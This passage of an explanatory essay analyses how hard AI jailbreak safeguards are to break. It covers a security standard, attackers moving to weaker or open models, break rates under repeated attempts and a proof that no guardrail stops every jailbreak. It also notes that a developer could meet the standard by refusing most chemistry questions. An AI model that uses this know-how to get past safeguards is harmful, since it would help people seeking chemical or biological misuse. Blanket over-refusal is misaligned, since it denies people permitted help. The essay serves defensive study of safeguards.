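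That makes the standard more useful for identifying developers that neglect security than for certifying that a model is secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, and use it to decide which models need closer testing. Such a baseline has been missing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or how they compare across models.

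Timm and colleagues recommend that companies meet the standard with layers of probes and filters like those Anthropic and OpenAI use, monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. They also advise testing combinations of attack techniques, since a gate that stops each technique alone may fail against two together.

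A company can train against a fixed list of attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, but until then a model's score could improve without the model becoming any harder to break by other means. The standard would also be more informative if it limited false positives, because a company can currently meet it by refusing most questions about chemistry.

### Switching to a weaker model

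An attacker whom one company stops can try another. If several models can do the same harmful task, and breaking them costs c1, c2, …, ck, the attacker needs to pay only

min(c1, c2, …, ck)

Grok's $102 is the lowest of the four estimates for the chemical requests in FAR.AI's test. The lowest estimate would stay the same even if Anthropic and OpenAI made their models ten times harder to break.

Open models lower the minimum further. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of that model to write most of the harmful requests, then built the marking schemes from its answers. So an open model had apparently given answers to the same requests that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would not answer, though perhaps less accurate ones.

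If only one model can do a task, its gate alone determines how hard it is for an attacker to get help with it. Once a rival model can do the task, the rival's gate matters too, and more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. In the UK AISI results that *State of Jailbreaks* describes, capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

A strong gate still has some use when a substitute exists, because some people will give up after a refusal and others will attract attention as they move between services. But it is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, who can run an open model privately.

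### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers newer models. It includes separate tests of chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models and reports the chance that one attempt breaks them. The last two columns of the table are calculated for an attacker who makes ten attempts, assuming each has the same independent chance of success.

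| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, ten attempts | Biological, ten attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 44% | 47% |

iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, but it gives no rates for repeated attempts. The direction is what one would expect. Cisco saw a similar effect in an earlier study of eight open models, where, according to Help Net Security, attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

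The ten-attempt figures could be too low for attackers who learn from each refusal and too high for those who repeat failed ideas. Attackers' results varied widely in Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in November, where 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had the same independent chance, a person who sent 100 would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, so skill and persistence probably mattered a great deal.

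A break in these tests may also unlock only one answer.

### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no gate can stop every jailbreak. The paper adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

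Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, that prompts can be of any length, and that a checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof it can verify. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A policy that prohibits any prompt prohibits infinitely many, because an attacker can always add a harmless opening to make a longer one.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement that no program of n bits or fewer outputs a given prompt. There are only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts.
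3. Write a program that searches through all prohibited prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt. The program then outputs that prompt.
4. This program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log2 n to write down n, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even though the statement is often true.

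Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, and extends the argument to real systems with a limit on prompt length. In the argument, the checker can't prove a statement about how short a program can produce a given prompt. But that statement has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful, and a gate can block the prompt without proving it. A gate that blocks every prompt also has no bypass, so the conclusion can't hold for every possible gate without a further assumption.

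*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers gates that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It shows that no automatic gate can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one if the danger lies in the program's behaviour. An operator can block every dangerous program only by also blocking some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) adds that a time limit makes it possible in principle to tell whether a program is safe, but a checker that is always right must use nearly all of the allowed time on some cases. If no guard can enforce a policy exactly, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) recommends writing the policy on the assumption that its enforcement will include errors.

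None of these results shows how hard it is to find a prompt that works. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing one. A bypass is harmless if nobody can find it, and the proof holds whether breaking the gate takes ten minutes or ten years.

Vassilev therefore aims for a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. He recommends constant red-teaming, updates after each new jailbreak, and preparations to limit the damage when one succeeds. Updates can make attacks harder even though they never make the guardrails unbreakable, because a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the new ones.

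The cost needed to deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A price of $14,200 would deter most casual users but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Later attackers may pay nothing, since anyone can reuse a published universal jailbreak until the company blocks it.
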